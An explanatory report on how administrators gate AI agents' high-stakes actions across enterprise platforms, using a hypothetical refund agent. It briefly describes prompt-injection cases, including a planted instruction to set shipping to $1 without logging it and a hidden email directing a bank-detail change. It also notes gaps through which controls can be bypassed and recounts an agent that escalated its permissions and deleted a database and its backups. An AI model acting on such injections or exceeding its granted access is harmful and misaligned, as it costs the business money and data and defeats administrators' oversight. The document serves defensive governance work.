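# Administrator controls over high-stakes actions in enterprise agent platforms

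## What are enterprise agent platforms, and which actions need a gate?

An enterprise agent platform is a cloud service on which a company builds, runs and supervises AI agents that work inside its business systems. In an agent, a language model chooses steps and carries them out by calling tools. An agent can look up an order, change a customer's record, give an employee access to a folder or send money back to a card. The person who builds an agent, called a maker, is often an employee in sales or customer service with no background in IT. An administrator sets rules for many agents across the organization, most of which other people built.

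The older kind of chatbot follows a script. Microsoft's undated *Copilot Studio overview* still gives an example. A maker writes a topic named "Store hours", a customer asks when the shop opens, and the software matches the question to the topic. The conversation then follows branches the maker defined until the customer gets the hours of one store. Anyone can read every possible path in advance, and the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

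An agent is given a goal rather than a fixed set of steps. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), told the company's annual conference that agents are flexible because they are "instructed with intentions and goals", as Kelly reported in *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, Salesforce's earlier AI could recommend a next step, but a person still had to take it, whereas its agents take it themselves. That person was also a safeguard, which a gate partly restores. A gate is any control that can block an action or hold it before it takes effect.

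Vendors call both kinds of software "agents", so the tools attached to a product are a better guide to its risk than its name.

### The five product families

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a low-code tool, makers describe an agent in plain language or assemble it in a visual editor. They attach connectors, which are packaged links to services such as email or a database. They work in the company's tenant, its separate space on Microsoft's cloud, which administrators divide into environments, such as development and production, each with its own rules. A companion product, Agent 365, keeps a register of agents from Microsoft and other vendors, with more than 50 million entries by November 2026 according to Microsoft (2026). A newer product, Autopilot, began to reach customers in Microsoft's Frontier program on November 17, 2026, according to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026).

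Salesforce's Agentforce works on the customer records a company already keeps in Salesforce. An agent's maker splits it into subagents, one for each kind of request, and gives each its own instructions and actions ("action" is Salesforce's word for a tool). eWeek's *Salesforce Agentforce* dates the product's major rebuild, Agentforce 360, to October 2025. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* announces changes to key terms as of April 2026, and older material calls subagents "topics".

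ServiceNow sells software for IT tickets, personnel requests and similar internal work. According to its undated product page, *Put AI Agents to work for you*, makers build agents in AI Agent Studio, employees reach them by chat or voice through ServiceNow Otto, and administrators supervise them, along with agents from other vendors, in AI Control Tower. ServiceNow's agents communicate with outside agents through Action Fabric.

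Google's Gemini Enterprise is the application that employees use, while Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is where developers build and govern agents. The Agent Platform replaced Vertex AI on April 22, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). That day, Agent Identity was generally available, meaning Google offered it for ordinary production use. Agent Registry was in public preview, open to anyone for trial, and Agent Gateway, the checkpoint for an agent's network traffic, was in private preview.

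AWS offers Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services that developers combine. One runs the agent, another turns existing software into tools, and others handle identity, monitoring and rules. The rules service, Policy, became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). In the first week of December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, which blocks tool calls that break a company's policies (Pogorelec, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, 2026). Greenlight was still in preview that week (Millward, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, 2026).

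### The path of a $900 refund

A hypothetical retailer's customer-service department has an agent with three tools: one reads complaints, one looks up orders and one issues refunds. A customer writes that a $900 television arrived with a cracked screen and asks for a refund.

The agent can start from a message in a chat window or from an event trigger, such as an email arriving in the complaints inbox. With an event trigger, the agent starts with no user present.

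Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering* describes how Agentforce handles a message. Software matches the message to a subagent and runs any scripted actions that must come first. It then sends the model the subagent's instructions, the available actions and the conversation so far. The model can run an action, ask the customer for more detail or answer. After an action, it receives the result and chooses again. In the retailer's case, the model would probably look up the order, find a $900 television delivered on Tuesday, and then choose the refund tool.

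The model expresses that choice as a tool call, a structured request with a name and input values, such as issue_refund with the order number and an amount of 900. The call is only text, so no money moves until other software acts on it. Most of the controls that can stop a particular refund apply after the model makes the call and before that software carries it out.

To carry out the call, the platform needs a credential that the payment service will accept. The credential belongs to an account called the run-as identity, and the agent acts with that account's permissions. The account can be the agent's own or that of the person it is helping, and Google Cloud supports both. AWS advertises that AgentCore manages credentials for outside services such as Salesforce and the payment company Stripe, so developers don't have to write the code for this themselves.

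The payment service is the target system. It checks that the account is allowed to issue refunds, then pays. It normally doesn't receive the complaint or any photograph of the screen, so it can't check whether the refund is deserved. If the permission has no upper limit, the account can issue a $900 refund as well as a $9 one.

Finally, the platform records the action in an audit log, along with who or what took it, when, and under which permission. Google's platform, launched in April 2026, assigns each agent a unique cryptographic ID for this purpose and refers to it for every action, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

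When a vendor advertises a "check", its place in these steps determines what it can prevent. Agentforce ends its sequence with a grounding check, which tests whether the reply rests on accurate information and stays within the subagent's scope. Because the actions have already run by then, the check can stop a false sentence from reaching the customer but can't stop a mistaken refund.

An administrator can intervene at four points along the path:

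| Point | What a control can do there | The $900 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Limit the connectors and tools that a maker may attach | The agent reads orders but has no refund tool |
| Publishing | Require a review before anyone can use the agent or tool | A reviewer notices that the refund tool has no upper limit |
| Tool call | Check the tool, the inputs and the identity before the target system receives them | The platform refuses or holds a call for $900 |
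| Afterwards | Examine the log, stop the agent, withdraw its access | Finance staff find the refund the next morning |

Controls at the building stage are blunt, because banning the refund tool blocks a $9 refund as well as a $900 one. Review before publishing allows finer control. AWS's *Overview* of AgentCore, also undated, describes a registry in which an organization publishes, reviews and approves agents and tools. But a reviewer can't see the amount, order or customer, which are known only when the agent makes a tool call, so a rule such as "no more than $500 without a manager" has to be applied then. AgentCore's Policy service can apply such a rule because it intercepts every tool call that goes through its gateway before the call runs.

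Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, an undated documentation page, describes Agent Gateway as applying policies to all traffic that passes through it. This limits the design, because an agent that could reach the payment service another way, such as by using a key that a developer pasted into its code, would bypass those policies.

### Blocking, asking and recording

Controls also differ in what they do to an action. Some block it. On Google's platform, an agent can't connect to anything until an administrator grants access, a rule known as default deny. In November 2026, AWS added resource control policies, which let an administrator limit access to all of a company's AgentCore resources from one place. These policies govern who can reach the agents and gateways, but they would not by themselves block a large refund while allowing a small one.

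Other controls pause the action to get a person's response. Since May 2026, a tool behind AgentCore's gateway can pause mid-call and show the user a form, for example to confirm a refund, as AWS suggests. It matters a great deal who the user is, because if a retailer's agent is talking to a customer, the customer gets the form and will of course confirm. An approval step instead stops the workflow until a designated person, such as a supervisor at the retailer, decides. AWS made this possible in June 2026 by connecting AgentCore to Step Functions, its workflow service, where a company can place human approval around an agent's work.

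Recording an action doesn't stop it, so a log is not a gate by the definition above. A log can show the retailer on Wednesday that $900 left on Tuesday, which helps it catch a pattern but doesn't keep the money from leaving. The same rule can be used either to record actions or to block them. Google lets administrators run access controls in an audit mode, in which the gateway lets traffic through and logs what the rule would have blocked. Google Cloud sensibly recommends checking that log before switching to enforcement, but a company that never switches has no gate.

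ServiceNow's "kill switch" is one of the controls that act after an agent has acted. In a stage demonstration that Lichtenberg described in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (2026), one button revoked an agent's permissions and traced its actions across the systems it had touched. The button ends an incident but doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

### Fixed rules and judged rules

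A control can use a fixed rule or a judged rule. A fixed rule compares values, such as refusing a call if the amount is above 500. The same call always gets the same answer, and an administrator can test the rule in advance. A judged rule leaves the decision to a model. "Do not refund customers who appear to be acting in bad faith" is a reasonable policy, but no field in the tool call shows whether a customer is acting in bad faith, so the model has to interpret each case and may interpret similar cases differently.

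The platforms use both fixed rules and model-based checks. Google has fixed access rules as well as "semantic governance policies", which constrain an agent's use of tools in plain language and can address unsafe combinations of tools. Its Agent Anomaly Detection, from April 2026, flags unusual behavior using statistical models and a language model as judge, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Rules written in plain language are not always enforced by a model. AgentCore's Policy is a policy engine, a component outside the model that allows or denies each tool call by written rules. It accepts rules in ordinary English or in a policy language called Dogwood, and AWS describes the resulting control as deterministic.

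An instruction to the agent itself ("never refund more than $500") is weaker than either, because it is only part of the model's input and the model may not follow it. Salesforce tells makers in its guide that because instructions are non-deterministic, they do not replace coded business rules.

A defensible rule is that a model may propose a refund while fixed software decides whether it goes through. Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, goes further and says an enterprise cannot have a probabilistic solution at all. That can't be quite right, since ServiceNow's own agents rely on a language model to reason and plan.

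In a keynote covered in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), Garman argued for fixed controls by saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. The exact calculation, 0.999 to the power of 1,000, gives about 37%. It assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole job. That may be true of a long chain of dependent steps, but it fits refunds badly because each refund is separate. At the same error rate, 1,000 refunds would produce about one mistake, and whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the mistake is.

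### What makes an action high-stakes

A high-stakes action is one that is costly or hard to reverse, or that affects someone's money, access, data or rights. Taken literally, this definition covers every refund, but the agent would be of little use if a manager had to approve each one. Four criteria help to decide which actions need a gate.

Reversibility probably matters most, because it determines whether logging an action and correcting it later is enough. McDermott gave the example of an agent that gained elevated permissions and deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. McDermott told this story on the stage of a vendor that sells a control product, so it calls for some caution. It still illustrates the criterion well, because the company had no backups left to restore from and nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds.

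The amount is the easiest criterion to turn into a fixed rule because it is a number in the tool call. But a $500 limit per call would miss two $450 refunds on the same order unless the rule also adds them up.

A small change can be serious if it affects many people. ServiceNow's demonstration used a simulated prompt injection, which is a hidden instruction planted where an agent will read it. The instruction was to set shipping to $1 and not log the adjustment. This would matter little on one order, but as a pricing rule it would apply to every customer until somebody noticed.

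Legal effect is the hardest criterion to detect from a tool call. Suppose the agent emails the customer that the retailer accepts liability for the cracked screen. The call contains an address and some text, like any other email, but it may legally bind the retailer.

The $900 refund scores differently on each of these. It affects one customer. The sum is small for a large retailer but perhaps a day's profit for a small one, so no vendor can set the right threshold in advance. The refund is hard to reverse, because once the money is on the customer's card, the retailer can ask for it back but cannot simply take it. Both granting and refusing the refund can have legal effects. If the television did arrive broken, the customer may have a right to the refund, and refusing it is then a high-stakes action too. A gate on the refund tool would not stop that refusal, because the agent would send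 it as an ordinary email.

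## How do connector and data policies limit what agents can be built to do?

An agent in Copilot Studio reaches other systems mostly through connectors, so an administrator who controls the connectors controls much of what any agent can do. Administrators usually do this with a data policy, formerly called a data-loss-prevention (DLP) policy, which specifies the connectors that makers may use and combine. They write data policies in the admin center of Power Platform, the family of low-code products that includes Copilot Studio. The same policies cover apps and flows, Microsoft's name for automated workflows. Microsoft's documentation pages on data policies are undated.

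According to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*, every maker can use every connector until an administrator writes a policy. Once a policy blocks a connector, makers can't attach it to an agent. Because reviewers miss things, blocking a dangerous connector is more reliable than counting on them to spot it before the agent goes live.

### Business, Non-business and Blocked

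A data policy sorts connectors into three groups: Business, Non-business and Blocked. Makers can't use Blocked connectors. Connectors in the other two groups work normally, but a single agent can't combine Business connectors with Non-business ones.

In an example policy from Microsoft's *Connector classification*, SharePoint and Salesforce are in the Business group and Gmail is in the Non-business group. A maker can build something that uses SharePoint with Salesforce, but not with Gmail. Company documents stored in SharePoint therefore can't pass into a Gmail message, at least not within one app or flow.

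The policy checks only which connectors a maker has combined, not the data itself, so it blocks an agent that would send a lunch menu to Gmail as well as one that would send a customer list. Microsoft also uses the name "data loss prevention" for a feature of Purview, a separate product that does inspect content. The Purview feature applies only narrowly to Copilot Studio agents. According to Microsoft, it can keep an agent from processing SharePoint content that has a particular sensitivity label.

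In a new policy, every connector starts in the Non-business group, so the policy doesn't separate any connectors until an administrator moves some of them to another group.

The administrator also chooses a default group for connectors that Microsoft adds later. This group is Non-business unless someone changes it, and Microsoft advises keeping that setting and moving each new connector manually after evaluating it. Devaney's *8 Power Platform DLP Policy Best Practices* recommends Blocked instead. NHS.net Connect, which provides Microsoft services to England's National Health Service, blocks new connectors and takes requests for exceptions, according to its *DLP Policy* page.

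Microsoft's advice makes sense for keeping business data from leaking into a new service, but it's weaker for controlling high-stakes actions. Any maker can use a new payments connector placed in Non-business, and that connector can move money without touching any business data. Devaney's setting seems better here, though it means more requests to the administrator.

### The refund agent under a data policy

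Suppose a maker at the retailer wants the complaints agent to send customers' order histories to an outside survey service. The administrator has put the order database, the payment service and the Outlook inbox in the Business data group, and the survey service in Non-business. Copilot Studio won't publish an agent that connects to both the order database and the survey service. Even if the model tries to follow a hidden instruction in a customer's email to send order histories to the survey service, the agent has no tool that can do it.

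The agent can still send the same order history by email. It needs Outlook to answer complaints, Outlook is in the same group as the order database, and an email can go to anyone. The administrator can't block Outlook either, because Microsoft lists it among the connectors that a data policy can't block, along with Teams, SharePoint and Dataverse, Power Platform's own database.

Connector groups cannot express a rule such as "refunds over $500 need approval". The administrator assigns the whole payment connector to a group before there is any refund amount to check. A data policy also cannot hold a refund until a manager decides, because it can only permit or refuse.

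Moving the payment connector to Blocked would stop every refund. It would be worse to move it to Non-business, because a maker could then build an agent that issues refunds but can't look up the orders.

### What else an administrator can block

Data policies also control features of Copilot Studio that aren't links to outside services at all. Microsoft lists these features among the connectors as "virtual connectors", which work as on/off switches. The main options in Microsoft's Copilot Studio documentation are:

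| What the administrator blocks | What makers can no longer do | Why it matters to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat without authentication | Publish an agent that anyone with the link can use | Strangers can't ask for refunds anonymously |
| HTTP requests | Have an agent call a web address directly | An agent can't reach the payment service without its connector |
| Knowledge sources | Let an agent draw on documents, SharePoint or public websites (each has its own switch) | An agent can't base a refund decision on a web page that someone else controls |
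| Channels | Publish to Teams, WhatsApp, Facebook and others (most have their own switch) | An internal agent stays off public channels |
| Connectors as tools | Give an agent the actions in a chosen connector | An agent has no refund tool |
| Skills | Extend an agent with skills | An agent can't gain functions that nobody has reviewed |

The switch for HTTP requests matters because makers can use HTTP, the protocol of the web, to reach a service without a packaged connector. If the administrator blocks the payment connector but allows HTTP requests, a maker who has a key to the payment service can still call it directly.

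According to Microsoft's Copilot Studio page, administrators can also use data policies to block event triggers, by blocking the connector named "Microsoft Copilot Studio". However, *Connector classification*, another Microsoft page, lists that connector among those administrators can't block.

### Why blocking a connector also blocks MCP tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools in other systems. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools, such as "find payment" and "issue refund". An agent connects to the server, reads their descriptions and calls the ones it needs. Developers don't have to write a separate integration for each pairing of agent and system.

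Copilot Studio reaches MCP servers through Power Platform connectors. When an administrator blocks a connector, the agent loses every tool on any server it reaches through that connector. The administrator doesn't need to know what the tools are called or how many there are.

It is a blunt method, because a payment provider's server may well offer harmless lookups alongside refunds, and blocking the connector removes both.

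### Filtering by address

An administrator can restrict a useful connector without blocking it by using endpoint filtering, which limits the addresses the connector may reach. It works for only a few connectors, including HTTP, SQL Server (a database product) and SMTP (for sending email). In Copilot Studio it also covers SharePoint sites and public websites that makers use as knowledge sources.

The administrator writes an ordered list of address patterns, each marked Allow or Deny, and the last entry covers everything else. For the retailer, the list might allow addresses that begin with the courier's tracking page and then deny all others. If the payment service used different addresses for lookups and refunds, the list could allow lookups and deny refunds. But the last entry is Allow by default, so a list that only denies a few addresses leaves the rest of the internet open.

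More seriously, according to Microsoft's *Connector endpoint filtering (preview)*, the filter checks only addresses that a maker fixed while building and ignores those that the software assembles as it runs. In Microsoft's example flow, the maker stored the server and database names in variables. The filter didn't evaluate them, and the flow ran successfully.

This gap matters more for agents than for fixed workflows because agents often fill in values as they work. Endpoint filtering will catch a careless maker, but it won't reliably stop a determined one or an agent that follows a planted instruction. Microsoft planned to make the feature generally available on March 31, 2022, but postponed the release, and the documentation still labels it a preview.

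### Where a policy applies, and when it takes effect

A tenant administrator can apply a policy to every environment, to chosen environments, or to all except a few. The retailer might let developers try the payment connector in a test environment and block it everywhere else.

Administrators can easily overlook custom connectors, which makers build for services that have no standard connector. A tenant-wide policy classifies these connectors by web address, but by default it ignores them. If no other rule covers a custom connector, makers can combine it with both Business and Non-business connectors. A maker at the retailer could build one for the survey service and use it to reconnect that service to the order database, with no error message.

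A policy applies both when makers build agents and when those agents run. In Copilot Studio, a maker whose agent breaks a policy sees an error and can't publish it. The maker can download a file that lists each violation and send it to the administrator. Microsoft has enforced this in all tenants since early 2025.

For agents already in use, a change of policy takes longer. Microsoft's *Data policies* describes the sequence:

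1. Power Platform saves the new policy and copies it to each environment.
2. Apps, flows and agents check periodically for changes.
3. The platform compares each one with the new policy and suspends any that violate it.
4. If the policy blocks a whole connector, the platform disables existing connections to it.
5. Anything still running fails when it tries to use a blocked connection, action or MCP server.

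A data policy change usually takes effect in less than an hour, but in extreme cases it can take 24. An administrator who finds an agent issuing bad refunds at noon shouldn't count on a data policy to stop it by one o'clock. Withdrawing the agent's access to the payment service would be a safer first step.

A mistaken policy can also stop useful work across a company. According to Microsoft's *Announcing major DLP enhancements for Power Automate and Copilot Studio*, if an administrator reverses a policy change, the platform restarts compliant flows that it suspended in the previous seven days. Microsoft completed the rollout of run-time enforcement in June 2025, according to the same announcement.

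### Do action-level rules close the gap?

Connector and data policies let an administrator allow a connector but block particular actions within it. In an example from Microsoft, makers can use the SQL Server connector but not its "Delete row" action. At the retailer, the administrator could let agents look up payments but block refunds, if the payment connector offers these as separate actions.

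Connector action rules still can't enforce the $500 limit. Microsoft's *Connector action control* shows that a rule contains only the action's identifier and either Allow or Block, with no field for an amount, a customer or an approver's name.

These rules also don't work for custom connectors or for the connectors that a data policy can't block. For example, a data policy can't stop an agent from sending an email through Outlook or deleting a record in Dataverse, which are probably among the most common high-stakes actions that agents take.

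A further setting decides what happens when a connector gains new actions, as happened recently in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. Its connectors to outside apps used to be read-only. According to Heil (2026), in *Copilot Cowork Governance*, Microsoft announced on November 9, 2026, that they could also create, update and delete data, after a rollout that began in early October. Copilot asks the user before each change, but the user can select "Always allow" for a tool (Xcelcor, *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps*, 2026).

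Those connectors are separate from the ones in Copilot Studio, and administrators control them in a different place. But any connector can change in this way after an administrator has approved it. An administrator can set a data policy to block a connector's new actions until someone has reviewed them.

### Advanced connector policies

Microsoft's newer system, advanced connector policies, drops the Business and Non-business groups and blocks all connectors and actions except those an administrator has permitted. New connectors stay blocked until someone adds them to the permitted list. The system is off until an administrator turns it on.

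An advanced connector policy can restrict Outlook, Dataverse and the other connectors that ordinary data policies can't block, but only in Managed Environments, which require premium licenses. Microsoft's *Advanced connector policies (preview)* describes these connectors as allowed by default, so an administrator has to remove them from the list of allowed connectors.

Administrators can block a whole MCP server but not a single tool on it, at least in the preview version. If a server offers both "find payment" and "issue refund", an agent that needs the first tool therefore gets the second as well.

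This product's availability is unclear. Microsoft announced general availability in its June 2026 feature update, and SAPinsider gives the date as June 4. However, itelio's copy of the notice has an added line saying that the feature "has been disabled" and that a new date will follow. On November 11, 2026, Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) described it as a control available to administrators. Microsoft may have restored it by then, but a company should check its own tenant before relying on it.

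Administrators can run the old and new systems together, in which case the stricter rule applies, or switch to the new one alone. Switching too early would be risky because the new system doesn't cover custom connectors, HTTP requests or the virtual connectors for Copilot Studio's own features, and the platform ignores all the older policies after the switch. A retailer that had blocked HTTP requests and anonymous chat under the old system could lose both protections by switching.

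Before tightening a connector or data policy, an administrator can look up which agents would stop working. Since June 2, 2026, a preview feature of Power Platform's inventory has shown the connectors and operations that each agent uses.

### The nearest equivalents on other platforms

The other four vendors also limit what an agent can reach, but their lists work at different levels.

Google's agent platform is the closest to Microsoft's newer system because it also uses default deny. On AWS, each gateway has its own list of targets, such as functions, web services or MCP servers, which a developer registers. The gateway offers agents only the tools from those targets. AWS's resource control policies apply across all of a company's gateways, but they don't set which tools each gateway offers.

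In Agentforce, the closest thing to a connector list is the set of actions that a maker assigns to each subagent. Salesforce also requires an administrator to register an outside address before custom code on the platform can call it. ServiceNow packages its links to outside systems as "spokes", which an administrator installs before anyone can build with them. These last two controls predate AI agents and also apply to ordinary automation.

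Microsoft's groups can prevent an agent from combining two permitted services, which a simple list can't do. If a list permits both the order database and the survey service, an agent can move data from one to the other. Google's semantic governance policies can also address such combinations, but a fixed grouping is more predictable.

A Power Platform data policy applies only within Power Platform, so a company that uses several platforms has to maintain separate limits on each. According to Microsoft, the Agent 365 register also shows which tools each agent from a connected platform uses. An administrator could use it to find every agent that has a refund tool, but would need another control to limit what those agents refund.

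### Using a coarse control well

Connector-level control works best for actions that no agent in an environment should ever take. If no agent in the marketing department should move money, blocking the payment connector there prevents this regardless of what the model outputs or who built the agent. The block also limits the damage if an attacker takes over a maker's account, because the attacker can't build agents with that connector either.

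A data policy works badly when the same action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as with refunds. To handle this, the retailer's developers could write a small refund service that pays up to $500 and sends anything larger to a manager, and give agents access to it through a custom connector. The administrator would then use the data policy to keep makers from bypassing that limit, by blocking the payment provider's own connector and HTTP requests and restricting which other custom connectors makers can use.

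## How is each agent's authority limited to particular actions and records?

The retailer's complaints agent needs a refund tool, so its administrator can't block the payment connector. The administrator can instead limit the agent by setting separately who may invoke it, which actions it has, and whose permissions apply when it acts (its run-as identity).

Limiting who may use an agent does not limit what the agent can do, and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (updated September 1, 2026) warns against assuming that it does. A retailer could restrict the complaints agent to five trusted clerks and still have an agent that can refund any order in the database. Biometric Update's *amazon releases identity and access management service for agentic ai* (August 2025) reports that AWS's AgentCore Identity also handles access to the agent and access by the agent separately.

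### One refund agent, three run-as identities

Suppose a stranger opens the retailer's public chat, types in another customer's order number and asks for the $900 as a gift card. The agent has the same model, instructions and tools in every row of this table, and only its run-as identity changes.

| Run-as identity | What that account may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's own customer account | See the stranger's own orders | The lookup finds nothing and no money moves |
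| The maker's account (a finance manager) | See every order, issue any refund, open the payroll files | The refund can go through, and the payroll files are within reach too |
| An account created for the agent | See every order, issue refunds | The refund can go through, but the agent can't reach payroll |

Running the agent under the customer's own account is the safest choice, but the agent then can't issue refunds, because customers can't refund themselves. A customer-service agent nearly always needs more authority than the person it is talking to, so a dedicated account is the realistic choice. A separate check must then confirm that the order belongs to the person asking.

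An internal agent is easier to secure. If it runs with the permissions of the store clerk using it, it can issue only refunds that the clerk could have issued directly.

### Who may invoke the agent

ServiceNow limits each agent's authority with access control lists, which set who can use the agent. An administrator can admit any signed-in user, users with particular roles (named bundles of permissions), or the public, including guests who haven't signed in. If the list names several roles, a user needs only one of them, so listing "clerk" and "refund training completed" admits every clerk, even those who haven't completed the training. To require all conditions, administrators have to write a stricter kind of rule in the underlying access control table, not in AI Agent Studio.

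An agent's tools, and the other agents it relies on, can have their own access lists. The user, or the account the agent runs as, must satisfy all of them, even those for tools that the request doesn't need. A clerk who lacks access to one of an agent's ten tools can't run the agent at all. This rule is safe but annoying, and an administrator may be tempted to fix the problem by opening the tool to everyone.

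If an agent has no list of its own, a ServiceNow installation activated on the Australia release denies it access. An installation upgraded from an earlier release keeps the older, permissive rule until an administrator opts in to the new one.

In Google's Gemini Enterprise application, an agent's state helps determine who can use it. Only the creator can use a private agent, while authorized users can use an enabled one. An administrator can suspend an agent, which leaves it visible with an explanation, or disable it, which hides it. Google Cloud also lets administrators require approval before employees share agents they have built.

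When one company's staff call an agent in another company's AWS account, AWS can require both the agent's owner to permit the caller and the caller's company to permit the call. AWS explains this in a worked example.

### Which actions and records the agent has

An Agentforce agent can run only the actions its maker has assigned to its subagents. It also has a user record, like an employee's, with a profile and permission sets that determine which kinds of records and which fields it can read or change.

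Salesforce's *Build Secure and Compliant AI Agents* shows both layers in a partner portal agent that answers questions about the partner program and opens support cases. Its specification lets it read four fields of a contact record and write five fields of a case. The subagent that opens cases has only the actions it needs.

Removing actions and setting field permissions limit an agent in different ways. Removing the refund action from a subagent stops refunds there, but the remaining actions can be as broad as their code allows. For example, a general "update record" action might change a delivery address or a credit limit. Field permissions can block changes to the credit limit while still allowing changes to the address.

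Salesforce also divides actions into public and private. A public action returns information that anyone may have, such as business hours. A private action returns nonpublic data or creates, changes or deletes records, so a refund is private. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, a set of requirements for partners who package actions for other companies, tells partners to label their actions as public or private in their documentation. The label shows the customer's administrator which actions need an identity check, but it does not block any action itself.

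### Borrowing the user's permissions

The simplest way to limit an internal agent is to have it act as the person using it. Employee-facing Agentforce agents run custom actions this way. ServiceNow calls this a "dynamic user" and makes it the default. AWS supports a version for outside services such as Google. The user signs in and consents, and AgentCore Identity stores temporary tokens that let the agent act for that user.

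Limiting an agent to its user's permissions works less well when those permissions are broad. Suppose the retailer's finance director asks the complaints agent to summarize the morning's emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. An agent with all the director's permissions might be able to carry it out.

ServiceNow limits an agent's authority through role filtering, which its older documentation calls role masking. The agent's builder approves a set of roles, and the agent inherits only those that the user also holds. If the builder approves only "read orders", the agent has only that role, even when the finance director uses it. Role filtering doesn't apply when the agent runs under its own account, because an administrator chooses that account's roles directly.

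AWS says administrators can set different rules for a developer and for the developer's agent. The MCP servers that AWS runs, four of which it launched in preview in late 2025, mark each request they pass on to other AWS services. Rules can treat marked requests differently from the developer's direct ones, so a developer could delete a database record by hand while the agent could not.

Callers can't forge these marks, because AWS adds them. A company that runs its own MCP server has to add equivalent tags in the server's code and trust that nobody has altered it. An agent that can run shell commands may also bypass the MCP server, and its requests then carry no mark.

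### When the agent has more authority than the user

According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for Copilot Studio, makers can choose whether each tool signs in with the end user's credentials or with credentials the maker provides. With the maker's credentials, users don't have to sign in to each service, and the agent works for people who have no account there.

Maker's credentials also make it easy to grant authority by accident. If the finance manager builds the complaints agent and finds in testing that refunds work, the test proves little, because the finance manager is already allowed to issue refunds. Once 200 clerks have the agent, each of them can request a refund under the finance manager's authority, and the payment service will treat the request as authorized. Maker's credentials may be acceptable for reading a shared list of store addresses. For refunds, a dedicated account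 with narrow permissions is better, and it keeps working after the finance manager leaves and IT closes their account.

ServiceNow's equivalent of a dedicated account is an "AI user", which has fixed roles no matter who invokes the agent. The company recommends it only for specific needs, such as a task that requires more privileges than the person invoking the agent has.

An AI user can have surprising effects when one agent calls another, because each component passes its run-as identity to the next. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, from September 2025, gives the rules. At the retailer, they could work out like this:

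1. A clerk who has no refund role starts a complaints workflow. ServiceNow checks the clerk's roles against the workflow's access list and lets the clerk in.
2. The workflow runs as a dynamic user, so it reaches the refund agent with the clerk's identity. The refund agent's list admits clerks.
3. The refund agent runs as an AI user that has the refund role.
4. The agent calls the refund tool. ServiceNow now checks the AI user's roles, not the clerk's, and the refund goes through.

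Nobody gave the clerk permission to issue refunds, and each setting looks reasonable by itself. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than its caller uses that authority on the caller's behalf. Role filtering wouldn't help, because it doesn't apply to AI users. The administrator could let only supervisors invoke the refund agent, which would stop the clerk at step 2. The list of who may invoke an agent matters much more when the agent has more authority than its users.

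### Checking the customer inside the action

A retailer can't limit use of its public refund agent to supervisors. Agentforce's customer-facing service agents run custom actions under the agent's own identity, which needs access to every customer's orders. Salesforce therefore requires partners' private actions for these agents to verify the customer and then restrict the data to that customer's records.

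Its example is an order lookup for a shopping application:

1. The agent sends a one-time password to the customer's email address, and the customer enters it in the chat.
2. A verification action stores the customer's record ID in a variable called VerifiedCustomerId.
3. The lookup action takes the ID from that variable and the order number from the customer.
4. The action looks for a matching customer record. If the ID is empty or matches nobody, it returns an error.
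5. The action retrieves only the orders that belong to that customer and returns the one with the requested number.

The stranger with someone else's order number now gets nothing, because the order doesn't belong to the stranger. This holds regardless of what the stranger says or what the model outputs. The same check inside the refund action would stop the gift card.

A careless maker could undo these protections at the third step by letting the model fill in the customer ID from the conversation. The stranger could then type another customer's ID, and the action would accept it. For this reason, Salesforce bars partners' actions from taking record IDs, object names or field names as user-controlled input. An order number is harmless as input because the action looks for it only among the verified customer's orders.

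A maker can also keep private actions out of the agent's reach until verification is complete, as Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* recommends. The agent then can't attempt a refund for someone it hasn't verified. The action still needs its own check, because a verified customer could ask about a neighbor's order, and only the action's code limits the search to the right person. An instruction such as "verify the customer before discussing orders" is weaker than either control.

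For less sensitive actions, Salesforce allows weaker verification, such as an email address plus a private detail about the customer. For a $900 refund, the retailer should probably use the one-time password or require the customer to sign in. None of these methods can show whether the television arrived broken.

### Giving each agent an identity of its own

An administrator can't give a refund agent fewer permissions than a delivery agent if both use the same account. AWS describes several levels of maturity in managing agent permissions. At the lowest level, agents use shared keys and the same roles as people. At the next level, each agent has its own role.

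Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, a feature of its Entra identity service, in preview in May 2025. It gave agents built in Copilot Studio their own entries in the same directory as employees, so an administrator can find an agent and manage its access separately from its maker's. This wouldn't help if an agent's refund tool still signed in with a finance manager's credentials, because the payment service would still apply the manager's permissions.

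Google connects an agent's identity more directly to the tools it can use. An entry in Agent Registry can be an MCP server, another agent or a web address, and an administrator can attach a policy that allows or denies particular agents access to it. These policies use identity and access management (IAM), the system that also controls people's access on Google Cloud. Google Cloud enforces them at Agent Gateway, through a component called Identity-Aware Proxy.

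At the retailer, the administrator could let the complaints agent use the payment server and block the marketing agent from it, even if both agents' code contains the server's address. Because the policy applies to the server, the simplest way to allow payment lookups but not refunds would be to put the two functions on separate servers.

AWS previewed IAM for agents on December 1, 2026, and said in its announcement that companies were giving agents "no more access than the person it's working for" (quoted in KBY Technologies, *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, 2026).

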